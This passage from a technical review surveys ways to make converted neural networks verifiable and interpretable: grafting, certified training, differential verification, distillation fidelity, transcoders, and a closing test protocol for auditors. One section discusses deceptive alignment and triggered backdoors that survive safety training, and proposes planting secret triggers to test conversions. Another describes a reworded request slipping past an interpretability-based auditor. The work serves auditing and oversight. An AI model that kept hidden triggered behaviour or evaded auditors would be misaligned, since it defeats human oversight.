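4. Fine-tune the weights and the new linear functions for 100 epochs, then run the verifier.

The table shows the effect of grafting half the neurons. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. Each pixel could change by 0.1 for MNIST and by 2/255 for the other datasets. The time limit was 300 seconds per image.

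| Network | Unstable neurons | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Verified accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 layers | 31.3% → 5.9% | 99.3% → 98.7% | 97.1% → 92.7% | 0.1% → 82.3% | 262 → 40 |
| SVHN, 7 layers | 10.8% → 3.1% | 89.7% → 78.8% | 75.7% → 63.9% | 16.7% → 57.8% | 218 → 17 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 15.9% → 5.4% | 80.0% → 74.1% | 62.2% → 58.8% | 37.4% → 50.4% | 128 → 39 |
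| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 17.8% → 4.3% | 84.9% → 62.2% | 68.1% → 47.7% | 1.3% → 39.1% | 122 → 43 |

Accuracy under attack fell in every row, so grafting doesn't seem to make networks more robust, but it does make their robustness easier to measure. Before grafting, the MNIST network's true robust accuracy could have been anywhere from 0.1% to 97.1%. Afterwards it was between 82.3% and 92.7%. On CIFAR-10, a larger network with 17 million parameters didn't fit in the verifier's memory before grafting. Afterwards it reached a verified accuracy of 28.3%, but its ordinary accuracy fell sharply, from 90.7% to 62.6%.

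The choice of neurons matters a lot. Grafting a random half of the MNIST network's neurons gave a verified accuracy of only 12%.

Chen and colleagues also compared grafting everything at once with grafting in small portions over 100 epochs. On the four-layer CIFAR-10 network, the gradual version had higher ordinary accuracy (75.4% versus 74.1%) but lower verified accuracy (49.0% versus 50.4%), and it kept slightly more unstable neurons. Gradual conversion therefore seems to strike a different balance between ordinary and verified accuracy rather than improve the trade-off.

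### Growing the perturbation during training

*Certified training* computes the loss from the worst logits that the verifier's bounds allow for any perturbation up to a radius ε, instead of from the network's actual logits. If the prediction from these worst-case logits is still correct, the network is provably robust on that example.

Training usually begins with ε = 0 and increases it slowly to the target radius. In the two-neuron example, if x varies by up to ε around ½, the simple lower bound on y is 2.5 − ε. At ε = 0 this bound equals the network's actual output, so the certified loss is the same as the ordinary loss, and an ordinary trained network is a natural place to start. At ε = ½ the bound is 2, although the true minimum is still 2.5. The schedule is a continuation method with λ = ε/ε_target that changes the loss but not the architecture.

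Growing the radius slowly matters because bounds widen from layer to layer. If training starts at the full radius, the bounds can be so loose that the easiest way to tighten them is to switch neurons off. Chen and colleagues note that many certified-training methods increase the number of inactive neurons, which often lowers ordinary accuracy. These methods can also be slow. Two earlier methods needed 2,000 and 3,200 epochs on CIFAR-10, compared with 100 to 200 for adversarial training.

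On the four-layer CIFAR-10 network, Chen and colleagues' certified-training baseline reached 58.0% ordinary accuracy and about 47.6% verified accuracy after 16.3 hours. Adversarial training followed by grafting reached 74.1% and 50.4% in 1.1 hours. But this compares grafting with only one certified-training method, at a small radius. At a radius of about 8/255, Xiao and colleagues list a certified-training result by Mirman and colleagues with 54.2% ordinary accuracy and 35.2% verified accuracy, compared with 40.5% and 20.3% for stability training. Certified training may therefore be better for larger perturbations.

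It also tends to produce a network that verifies well with only one kind of bound. Xiao and colleagues cite a finding that two certification methods each worked much less well on a network trained for the other. Stability training and grafting should help almost any verifier that splits on ReLUs.

### Simplifying the problem without changing the function

Some methods make verification easier without changing what the network computes. In *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023) delete neurons that are always off and merge those that are always on.

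In their example, both inputs vary between −1 and 1, and three neurons that are always on contribute x₁ − x₂ + 1 to the first output and 3x₁ + x₂ + 7 to the second. Two new neurons can compute these sums directly. The first sum can fall to −1, and a ReLU would turn negative values into 0, so the method adds 1 before the ReLU and subtracts it afterwards. A layer ends up with one merged neuron for each neuron in the next layer, however many always-on neurons it had. The output layer is usually small, so Zhong and colleagues start at the last hidden layer.

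The reduced networks had on average 10.6 times fewer ReLUs, yet α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, ran only 1.5 times as fast. This makes sense, because the reduction keeps the unstable neurons, so a verifier may still have to check up to 2^U cases, where U is the number of unstable neurons. The reduction only makes each case faster to check. It is also exact only inside the chosen region, so a new region needs a new reduction.

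The verifier in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does reduce the number of cases, by looking for neurons that become stable partway through the search. Suppose the two-neuron network had a third neuron, ReLU(x − 0.6), which is unstable for x between 0 and 1. In the case where the second neuron is on, x is at most ½, so the third neuron must be off and the verifier needn't split on it.

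An earlier version of the verifier solved four of 51 hard problems within 15 minutes each. Looking for newly stable neurons raised this to six, and running many cases in parallel instead raised it to 14. Doing both raised it to 38, and adding restarts raised it to 48.

*Clip-and-Verify* (December 2025) uses the same kind of information to shrink the input region. If a case requires x to be at most ½, the verifier cuts off everything above ½ and tightens every neuron's bounds over what remains. On one set of control problems, this reduced the number of subproblems from 142 million to 5.3 million. A harder task was to prove that a controller keeps a simulated drone stable. The verifier finished it in 29 hours, using 1.5 billion subproblems. Without clipping, the same verifier had not finished after three days.

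Combined with another recent technique, *Clip-and-Verify* verified 131 of 200 problems on CIFAR-100 and 144 of 200 on TinyImageNet, a benchmark of small photographs. At most 168 of the CIFAR-100 problems and 157 of the TinyImageNet problems could be true, so verifiers now settle most such problems without altering the network. They do less well on transformers. On a set of small image transformers, *Clip-and-Verify* raised the share of verified problems only from 59% to 61%, although none of the remaining problems had a known counterexample.

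### When a certificate carries over

Duong and colleagues point out that stability training and grafting "do not verify the original neural network", a problem that the exact methods avoid. To apply the changed network's certificate to the original, someone must bound the difference between the two models over the whole region.

Let f be the original model and g the converted one. Suppose a verifier has proved that, throughout the region, g's logit for the correct class y exceeds that of every rival j by at least m. Suppose also that no logit of f differs from the same logit of g by more than δ anywhere in the region. Then

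f_y − f_j = (g_y − g_j) + (f_y − g_y) − (f_j − g_j) ≥ m − δ − δ

The original model therefore makes the same prediction throughout the region whenever m > 2δ. With a margin of 1.2 and δ = 0.5, the original's margin is at least 0.2 and the certificate carries over. With δ = 0.7, the lower bound is −0.2, so the result is inconclusive. The rule is somewhat conservative. If the conversion raised every logit by 0.7, the margins wouldn't change, so a direct bound on the change in f_y − f_j could be much tighter than 2δ.

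Test data can't supply δ, because they cover only a few points in the region. To run a network on encrypted data, engineers replace its activation functions with polynomials, which are accurate only within a chosen range and diverge outside it. For example, engineers usually estimate that range from sample data, but Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026), in *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, found that slightly perturbing the inputs could push some neurons out of range. In one CIFAR-10 network, such perturbations corrupted the output for about 47% of ordinary images.

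They then built polynomial networks with a proved δ that holds for every permitted input. The GELU networks did much better than the ReLU networks, because GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU and polynomials approximate smooth functions more closely. The last column shows the result of applying the transfer rule.

| Network | Accuracy, original → polynomial | Range of logits in the data | Proved δ | Margin needed |
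|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, GELU | 98.93% → 98.93% | −18.9 to 25.0 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 |
| MNIST, ReLU | 98.64% → 98.64% | −32.0 to 19.7 | 2.93 | 5.86 |
| CIFAR-10, GELU | 69.56% → 69.50% | −13.9 to 17.2 | 0.93 | 1.86 |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 67.24% → 67.57% | −16.2 to 14.7 | 49.1 | 98.2 |

Almost any certificate would carry over for the MNIST network with GELU, but realistically none could for the CIFAR-10 network with ReLU, since the logits in the data span only about 31. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy still rose slightly, and the true difference may be far smaller than 49, but that possibility isn't enough to transfer a certificate.

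Grafting lowered accuracy on the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network by 22.7 percentage points, so the original and converted networks must disagree on at least that share of the test images. For those images, a certificate cannot be transferred between the networks, however tightly the difference between their outputs is bounded.

The simplest solution is to deploy the converted model, as with the decision trees that researchers extract from game-playing networks. Users then have to accept its lower accuracy.

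### Bounding the difference between two networks

For weight changes, such as deleting small weights, a simple way to compute δ is to follow the error through the layers. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses this approach for pruned networks, together with the 2δ rule. If e is the largest error after the previous layer, the error after the next one is at most

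a · e + d · H

where H is the largest possible activation entering the layer, a measures how much the pruned weights can amplify an error, and d measures the size of the weight change. Suppose H = 1, d = 0.01 and a = 2 in each of ten layers. The bound grows from 0.01 after the first layer to 0.03 after the second and 10.2 after the tenth. With a = 1 it would be only 0.1. Even a tiny change can therefore produce a useless bound in a deep network.

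*Differential verification* gives tighter bounds by tracking the difference between matching neurons. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) illustrates this with f(x) = 2.1x and g(x) = 2x for x between −1 and 1. Bounding each function separately gives −2.1 to 2.1 and −2 to 2, which only shows that the difference is between −4.1 and 4.1. Subtracting first gives 0.1x, which is between −0.1 and 0.1.

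ReluDiff applies this idea to whole networks. It goes through the two networks together and bounds the difference between each pair of corresponding neurons. If both neurons are always on, the difference passes through unchanged, and if both are always off, it becomes zero. Unstable neurons need an approximation. If the final bound is too loose, ReluDiff splits the range of the input that seems to influence the difference most and repeats the analysis on each part.

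This can make the difference between two networks much easier to bound than either network's output. When Paulsen and colleagues compared a network with an identical copy, ReluDiff proved in under a second that the outputs match, while a general verifier was still running after several hours.

They then tested 842 problems in which the second network was the first with its weights shortened from 32 to 16 bits. ReluDiff proved 745 of them, and no other tool proved more than 413. But it proved far fewer cases as network size increased, even though the networks were still small. When every pixel of a handwritten digit could change by up to 3 out of 255, ReluDiff proved all 100 cases for a network with 1,024 hidden neurons but only 22 of 100 for one with 4,096. The bound in these tests was δ = 1, which would require a margin above 2. The transfer rule also requires a bound on the rivals' logits,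 but ReluDiff checked only the target class's output.

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) improved the bounds and applied them to pruned networks, where the weights change more. Its tool, VeryDiff, proved 352 cases on handwritten digits, compared with 175 for the best general verifier. In the worst case, the problem is still as hard as ordinary verification.

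Bounding the difference didn't help to prove that two networks always choose the same class, and it slowed the proof down. Near a decision boundary the margin is close to zero, so even a tiny difference between the networks could change the chosen class. Teuber and colleagues therefore require agreement only where the original network is confident. If it gives one class a probability of at least 0.9, that class's logit must exceed every other by at least ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2. By the transfer rule, the two networks must then agree if no logit differs between them by more than about 1.09. With this weaker requirement, a proof can cover large parts of the input space instead of a small ball around one example. On networks that classify particle jets at CERN, VeryDiff proved 77 such properties, while the general verifier proved 18.

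These methods all depend on pairing neurons in one network with neurons in the other. ReluDiff requires the two networks to have identical structures, and VeryDiff requires them to have the same number of layers. If a model's attention is replaced with a recurrent module, its neurons can't be paired with the original's, so these tools can't compare the two. *SimCert* (2026) reports that existing differential verifiers don't support some kinds of compressed network, and offers a probabilistic certificate of similarity instead. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) describes verification as still limited even for networks with rounded weights.

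Another possibility is to reuse the proof. *MUC-G4* (2025) takes the combinations of neuron states that a verifier has ruled out for one network and checks whether they are also impossible in a compressed version. This worked well when compression only rounded the weights, because most neurons kept their on/off behaviour. It worked less well after pruning. The experiments reused proofs from the original network on the compressed one, but the approach might also work in reverse, from an easily verified converted model back to its original.

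Transfer therefore requires a conversion that changes the network enough to make verification easier, but not so much that the difference between the original and converted networks becomes hard to bound. Rounding weights keeps that difference easy to bound but does little to make verification easier. Grafting half the neurons makes verification easier, but the difference is then hard to bound. Grafting only the few most troublesome neurons might meet both conditions.

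### Changing a network temporarily

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's homotopy, described in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) and *Deep Learning Interpretation* (2020), avoids the transfer problem because it ends at the original network. They look for *flip points*, inputs to which a classifier gives equal scores for two classes. The distance from an example to its closest flip point is the smallest change that could alter the prediction. Searching for this point directly is hard because the network's gradients can vanish or explode. They therefore alter the network until they know a flip point, then restore the original weights in small steps on a fixed schedule. At each step they solve for the flip point again, starting from the previous solution.

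A network with one input and one ReLU shows how this works. Let the score of class A minus that of class B be

d(x) = 1 − x − 5 · ReLU(−x − 0.2)

At the example x = 0, the difference d is 1, so the network chooses A. Subtracting 1 from d makes x = 0 a flip point of the altered network. Restoring the original network means solving d(x) = 1 − λ as λ goes from 0 to 1. The solution that starts at x = 0 is x = λ, so the path ends at x = 1, where d = 0. Running the original network once at x = 1 confirms that this is a flip point.

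But there is a closer flip point at x = −0.5, where the ReLU outputs 0.3 and d = 1 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0. The altered network had a second flip point at x = −0.25, and the path from there leads to −0.5, but the method doesn't show that this second path exists. Trying more starting points reduces the chance of missing the closest flip point but doesn't eliminate it.

A flip point at distance 1 therefore proves that the network isn't robust to changes of size 1, but doesn't prove that it is robust to smaller ones. Proving robustness to smaller changes requires checking every input within that smaller range, as a verifier does. For x between −0.9 and 0.9, splitting on the single neuron gives two linear cases, and the case with the neuron on contains the flip point at −0.5.

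## Testing whether the converted model still computes the same thing

Verifiers can't yet bound the difference between two large language models over a whole region of inputs, so researchers have to judge most conversions by testing. The right test depends on whether the converted model is claimed to match the original's scores, outputs or mechanisms.

### What an average can't detect

Suppose a conversion raises the loss by 10 nats on one token in a million and changes nothing else. On that token, the model gives the right answer about 1/22,000 of its former probability, but the mean loss rises by only 0.00001 nats, which is too small to notice. GPT-2 XL's failures after LayerNorm removal showed up in the mean only because they were so extreme.

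Testing individual inputs helps, but it can only bound the likely failure rate. If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so after n tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 such tests, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures a day for a service that answers a million requests a day. GPT-2 XL failed at this rate on the unfiltered Pile, and a test on 1,000 sequences would have found no failures about 74% of the time.

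The 3/n bound applies only to inputs from the same source as the test set, so it doesn't cover bad inputs that an attacker searches for. It also assumes that the n tests are independent. Tokens from the same document aren't independent, so a million tokens from 1,000 documents may provide little more evidence than 1,000 independent tests.

### Equal accuracy, different answers

Two classifiers that are both 70% accurate could agree on as few as 40% of inputs. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) measured how often a distilled student gives the same top answer as its teacher. In the most informative experiments, the student had the same architecture as the teacher, so a perfect copy was possible.

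Student and teacher agreed on over 99% of test images when both were small networks reading handwritten digits, a very easy task. With ResNet-20 classifiers on CIFAR-100, they agreed on only 77.2%. Even on the images the student was trained to match the teacher on, they agreed on only 79.0% after 300 epochs and 83.3% after 5,000.

Stanton and colleagues attribute students' failure to match their teachers mainly to optimisation. They started students from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. When the teacher's share was 25% or less, training settled on a separate, worse solution. At 37.5%, agreement with the teacher jumped to nearly 100%. Starting from the weights the teacher had before training made no difference to agreement (77.1%).

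Gradual conversion starts from the original's final weights, which is an argument for using it instead of training a new student. The strength of this argument depends on the conversion. LayerNorm removal keeps every weight matrix, whereas a randomly initialised attention replacement must be trained from scratch to match the original. Stanton and colleagues found that even with identical weights, two networks with batch normalization can make different predictions, because each accumulates its own activation statistics.

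Similar activations are weak evidence that two models give the same answers. The ResNet-20 students had activation similarity (CKA) scores of about 0.89 to 0.94 with their teachers, but gave different answers from the teachers on 23% of test images.

Agreement also needs a control, since two accurate models will often agree just because both are right. Stanton and colleagues used students taught by unrelated teachers as the control. When the teachers were ensembles (several networks with averaged predictions), these students often agreed with a teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

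Some of the less faithful students outperformed their teachers, which an exact copy could never do. But *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that on small datasets, students that agreed more with their teachers also gained more from distillation, though agreement never reached 100%. The remaining disagreements might include the behaviour an auditor is investigating.

### Equal answers, different reasons

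Models with similar scores can work differently in ways that only unusual inputs reveal. *Using mechanistic interpretability to find in-distribution failure in toy transformer* describes two tiny models with test losses of 1.24 and 1.40. On one set of inputs unlike the training data, their losses were 0.73 and 6.42, but on another set the second model did better than the first.

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, define two models as mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both models' performance unaffected. A classifier that recognises animals by shape is not mechanistically similar to one that relies on the background, because changing the background reduces only the second classifier's performance.

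In the experiments, networks were trained on CIFAR-10 images with a small added box whose position gave away the correct class, and they learned to use the box. The networks were then fine-tuned on 2,500 images without boxes, either in the ordinary way or with a method designed to break the reliance on the box. The table gives accuracy when 60% of the original training images had boxes. In the last column, the box is correct but the picture comes from a random class, so a high score means the network follows the box.

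| Fine-tuning | No box | Correct box | Random box | Random picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Designed to break reliance | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

On clean images the two networks look interchangeable. With a misplaced box, they differ by 50 percentage points.

Lubana and colleagues also looked for low-loss paths between a network that used the box and one trained without boxes. The loss rose partway along straight lines between them, even after the neurons were reordered to match, but it stayed low along curved paths with a single adjustable control point, which were easy to find. A low-loss path is therefore very weak evidence that the mechanism is unchanged. A conversion generally follows a curve through weight space and often passes through several architectures, so its loss could stay low throughout while the mechanism changed completely.

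A barrier on the straight line is more informative. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that it always means the mechanisms differ, and they prove this for a simple network with one hidden layer. The absence of a barrier is weaker evidence that the mechanisms match. Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the target is x₁, and x₁ = x₂ throughout the training data. Then every model with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits the training data perfectly, so there is no barrier on the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). But the model at (1, 0) uses only x₁ and the model at (0, 1) uses only x₂, so on an input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 they output 1 and 0 respectively.

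The straight-line test can't compare different architectures. A more widely applicable check is to save checkpoints during the conversion and test each one on altered inputs, such as the misplaced boxes. A sudden change in the checkpoints' scores on these inputs would show roughly when the mechanism changed, even if the ordinary loss stayed the same.

### Complexity that moves out of sight

A new architecture can simplify the part of a network that researchers look at and leave the complexity somewhere else. A clear example comes from models that Anthropic trained from scratch. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the MLP's activation function with

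SoLU(x) = x ⊙ softmax(x)

This shrinks a signal spread over several neurons more than a signal concentrated in one. For example, (4, 0, 0, 0) passes through almost unchanged, but (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). The aim was to make the model represent each feature in its own neuron.

SoLU alone made models perform as if they were 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm straight after it restored their performance, and the neurons still seemed easier to interpret. Evaluators who didn't know which model a neuron came from could quickly suggest a meaning for about 60% of neurons in the SoLU models, compared with 35% in ordinary models. At 50 billion parameters, the gain was much smaller (42% compared with 33%).

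The LayerNorm also undoes the shrinking. Without its learned constants, it turns both (2, 0, 2, 0) and (0.02, 0, 0.02, 0) into (1, −1, 1, −1). Softmax divides all the neurons by one shared total, so that division cancels too:

LN(x ⊙ softmax(x)) = LN(x ⊙ exp(x))

The division therefore doesn't affect the model's outputs. It only changes the activations that researchers inspect, which they take before the LayerNorm.

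One neuron seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". When one of the researchers sorted about a thousand text examples by hand, weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text after the LayerNorm than before it. The test was informal and unblinded, but its result fits the algebra. Elhage and colleagues warn that someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could easily believe they had found every feature. They have since grown more pessimistic about the 60% figure, because evaluators saw only the text that activated each neuron most strongly. They took the hidden features as evidence of superposition. The recent findings about neurons call that interpretation into question, but the cancellation holds either way.

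Converted models can also carry out computation where an explanation might miss it. In the sparse-attention models, positions that have been shut off still add to the total that softmax divides by, and the Transformer Programs end in a classifier with real-valued weights. One check is to delete whatever the explanation leaves out and measure the loss again. For a SoLU model, this would mean setting weak activations to zero before the LayerNorm. If the loss rises a lot, the explanation is missing something the network uses.

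### Behaviour that retraining may delete or keep

Auditors often look for behaviour that normal use rarely triggers, such as writing flawed code only when the prompt contains a certain phrase. Nearly every conversion involves retraining, which could remove such behaviour or leave it intact.

Retraining directly tests a model only on the inputs in the retraining data. The conversion of GPT-2 XL used about 400 million tokens, enough for about 390,000 sequences of the model's maximum length. If a trigger occurs in one sequence per million, the chance that it would appear in this data even once is only about one in three. Adding a distillation loss wouldn't help much, because it compares the original and converted models on the same sequences.

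The box experiment shows how easily a learned behaviour can survive. The network mostly kept using the box because nothing in the clean images discouraged it. For language models, Barez and colleagues warn that safety training and red-teaming (searching for prompts that cause harmful behaviour) are not robust to deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developers' goals. They cite 2024 work by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to misbehave in response to a trigger and found that standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Since training meant to remove bad behaviour can fail, retraining that only aims to recover perplexity probably won't remove it either.

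Conversion could just as plausibly cause a model to lose abilities. Fine-tuning linear-attention models to copy text cut their accuracy on new text by more than half, so narrow retraining can badly damage abilities that its data doesn't exercise. Ordinary web text contains few examples of refusing dangerous requests, hence the warning that attention conversion on web text may weaken alignment.

These are mostly analogies, and measuring refusals and planted triggers before and after a conversion would give much better evidence. The main results for the conversions described so far are losses, benchmark scores, proofs and circuits, none of which is conclusive.

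An auditor can still use a converted model to learn about the original. If the converted model misbehaves on some input, the auditor can run the original on the same input to check whether it misbehaves too. Finding no misbehaviour in the converted model is much less informative, because the conversion may have removed misbehaviour that the original has.

### Explaining the original with a stand-in

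Leaving the original in use avoids any risk of deleting its behaviour. A *transcoder* is a wide, sparse network that takes the input of an MLP and imitates its output:

TC(h) = W_dec φ(W_enc h + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ MLP(h)

Only a few of a transcoder's many neurons, called features, are active at a time, and analysts read those features in place of the MLP's neurons. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders for models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found the transcoders at least as sparse, faithful and readable as sparse autoencoders.

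The match is far from perfect when transcoders replace every MLP. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the output of every later MLP. In an 18-layer language model, the replacement gave the same most likely token as the original on 50% of test prompts. This test was fairly harsh because it excluded the tokens that the original predicted most confidently. In image transformers, the transcoders in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos et al., 2026) captured about 85–95% of the variance in MLP outputs on average, but errors can compound when they replace several layers in a row.

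Ameisen and colleagues built a separate replacement model for each prompt. They froze the attention weights and normalization scales and added back the transcoders' errors, so the replacement's outputs match the original model's exactly by construction. Matching outputs don't show that the two models use the same mechanism. To test that, the researchers changed features in the original model and checked whether other features responded as they had predicted from their circuit diagrams. The results were mostly consistent with the predictions, with some deviations. The diagrams also don't explain why the model attends where it does.

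A stand-in can match a network's outputs and still misdescribe how the network computes them. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this with a transcoder as the stand-in for a network that computes the absolute value of each input separately, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). In 5% of the training examples, the input was the same vector, three ones followed by zeros. The transcoder learned a single feature that detects this vector and reproduces all of it, although the network has no such feature. Training favoured this solution because activating one feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than activating three.

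*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests a transcoder on a network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) in two steps. The transcoder matched both layers on all 16 possible inputs, but it had no active features in the second layer and computed the final answer directly from the inputs. Testing every possible input therefore couldn't have revealed the mistake, but disabling the first step's results could, because the original network depends on them and the transcoder's supposed circuit doesn't.

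Olah's remedy is to compare Jacobians as well as outputs. In the absolute-value network, each output responds only to its own input, whereas the memorised feature makes each of the three outputs respond to all three inputs. Penalising the squared difference between the two Jacobians,

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

removed the memorised feature, though it left the other features slightly distorted. The full matrices would be expensive to compute, but multiplying both by the same random vectors gives a cheap estimate. The same comparison could work for any conversion in which a new component has the same inputs and outputs as the old one.

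### Putting bounds on a stand-in

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the most formal criticism of these methods. They replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. In the worst layer of GPT-2, a sparse autoencoder's two sets had a Jaccard similarity of 0.27, equivalent to sharing 8 or 9 of the 20 features. With GPT-2's transcoders, the two sets shared 16 or 17. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the number of shared features fell to about 2 for the sparse autoencoder and 11 for the transcoders.

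In one illustration, a safety auditor sees features about growing a pathogen "culture" and blocks the request. After a small change in wording, the top features are about workplace culture, and the auditor allows it.

Ladner and Althoff then tried to prove how closely each stand-in matches the real component. They took a region containing every synonym-swapped version of a sentence and looked for the smallest δ such that, anywhere in the region, no entry of the stand-in's output differs from the component's by more than δ. They used an attack to find a lower limit on δ and a verifier to find an upper one. In GPT-2 both limits rose in later layers, so the worse match there isn't just a result of loose bounds.

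Retraining the layer-6 autoencoder with the verifier's bounds in the loss cut the proved δ by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell to 13.9. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 features provably remained for every permitted wording.

Some of that instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changes its predicted next token for 21% of the single-word replacements. A faithful account of an unstable model should be unstable too, so the overlap scores alone don't prove that the stand-ins are unfaithful. The bounds on δ are better evidence, but each covers only one layer and inputs close to one sentence. Ladner and Althoff can't yet combine them into a guarantee for a whole model.

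If MLP neurons are as sparse as Arora and colleagues found, analysts could often trace circuits through the original model's neurons instead of using a replacement model. They would still have to simplify and test the circuits, but they would not have to check that a second network matches the original.

### Training a readable model from the start

Training an interpretable model from scratch avoids the need to check fidelity to an earlier model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, with human-readable concepts built in. They first made a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens of text. Just before the matrix that produces the logits, a module in the model writes the final hidden vector as a sum of concept vectors and a remainder.

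The matrix is linear, so each token's logit splits exactly into the same parts. If three concepts contribute 1.2, 0.5 and −0.3 to a logit and the remainder contributes 0.4, the logit is 1.8. Raising or lowering a concept changes the model's computation, because the concepts are part of the network that people use.

Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. In smaller training runs, the performance penalty from the concept module stayed roughly constant as scale increased, and the concepts became easier to read.

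The exact split applies only to the last step. An ordinary transformer still determines which concepts are active, and the guarantee doesn't cover how it does this. A harmful behaviour could also pass through the remainder, or through a concept whose label doesn't quite fit. But the model has 8 billion parameters, which makes it much larger than any language model researchers have trained with sparse weights. The approach would suit someone about to train a new model, but it doesn't help with existing ones.

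The approaches give different guarantees about the deployed model:

| Deployed model | What analysts study | What is exact | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converted model | The same model | The analysis describes the network in use | Which of the original's behaviours survived |
| Original model | The converted model | Nothing, unless someone bounds the difference | Whether any finding applies to the original |
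| Original model | Transcoders | Outputs on one prompt, after adding back errors | The mechanism, and other prompts |
| Model trained to be readable | The same model | How each logit splits into concepts and a remainder | How earlier layers choose the concepts |

An auditor who converted an existing model would be in the position described in the second row, which is the weakest. For auditing, transcoders or the original model's own neurons seem safer. Conversion makes more sense when people are prepared to deploy the converted model.

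### A test protocol

The following tests would separate the effects of conversion from those of retraining and catch most of the failures described so far. Researchers should set the pass marks before running them.

1. Fine-tune a control. Train a copy of the original on the same data for the same number of steps, without changing its architecture, and repeat both runs with several random seeds. An untrained original is a useful second control when the method matches activations, given how well untrained guides have worked.

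2. Measure the difference on every input. Compute the KL divergence from the original to the converted model, and from the original to the control. Publish the median, the 99.9th percentile and the maximum as well as the mean. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one document in 100,000 exceeds some limit, the test needs about 300,000 independent documents with no violation.

3. Change the inputs. Include kinds of text that were missing from the retraining data, such as code, rare tokens and much longer documents. Then search for inputs that make the divergence as large as possible, with gradients or synonym swaps. Even a thorough search doesn't justify transferring a certificate.

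4. Compare calibration. Removing LayerNorm made GPT-2 overconfident although its loss barely changed. Stanton and colleagues also found that, among students of an ensemble, the one closest to its teacher was always the best calibrated, so a shift in calibration may be an early sign that the outputs have moved.

5. Plant rare behaviours. Before converting, train a copy of the original to respond to a secret trigger and to refuse a narrow class of requests. Convert that copy and a matching control, then count how often each behaviour survives. Planted behaviours may be easier or harder to remove than natural ones, so the original's existing refusals need testing too.

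6. Intervene on matching components. Disable or alter the same component in the original, the control and the converted model, and record the change in the logits, Δ, on many inputs. A simple score is

S = 1 − Σ‖Δ_converted − Δ_original‖² / Σ‖Δ_original‖²

where a score of 1 means identical effects and 0 is what a component with no effect at all would get. Suppose disabling a head lowers the right token's logit by 2.0 in the original, 1.8 in the control and 0.4 in the converted model. The control scores 0.99 and the converted model 0.36, so the conversion has changed the head's role and retraining alone hasn't.

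The intervention test is easiest when the conversion leaves most components in place, as LayerNorm removal does. Comparing weights isn't enough, because GPT-2's confidence neurons kept their characteristic weights after they had stopped working. When the parts of a new module have no counterparts in the old one, researchers can intervene on the inputs and outputs that the two modules share, or train bridges between the two models. A converted model that passes every test except the intervention test may be good enough to deploy, but not to explain the original.
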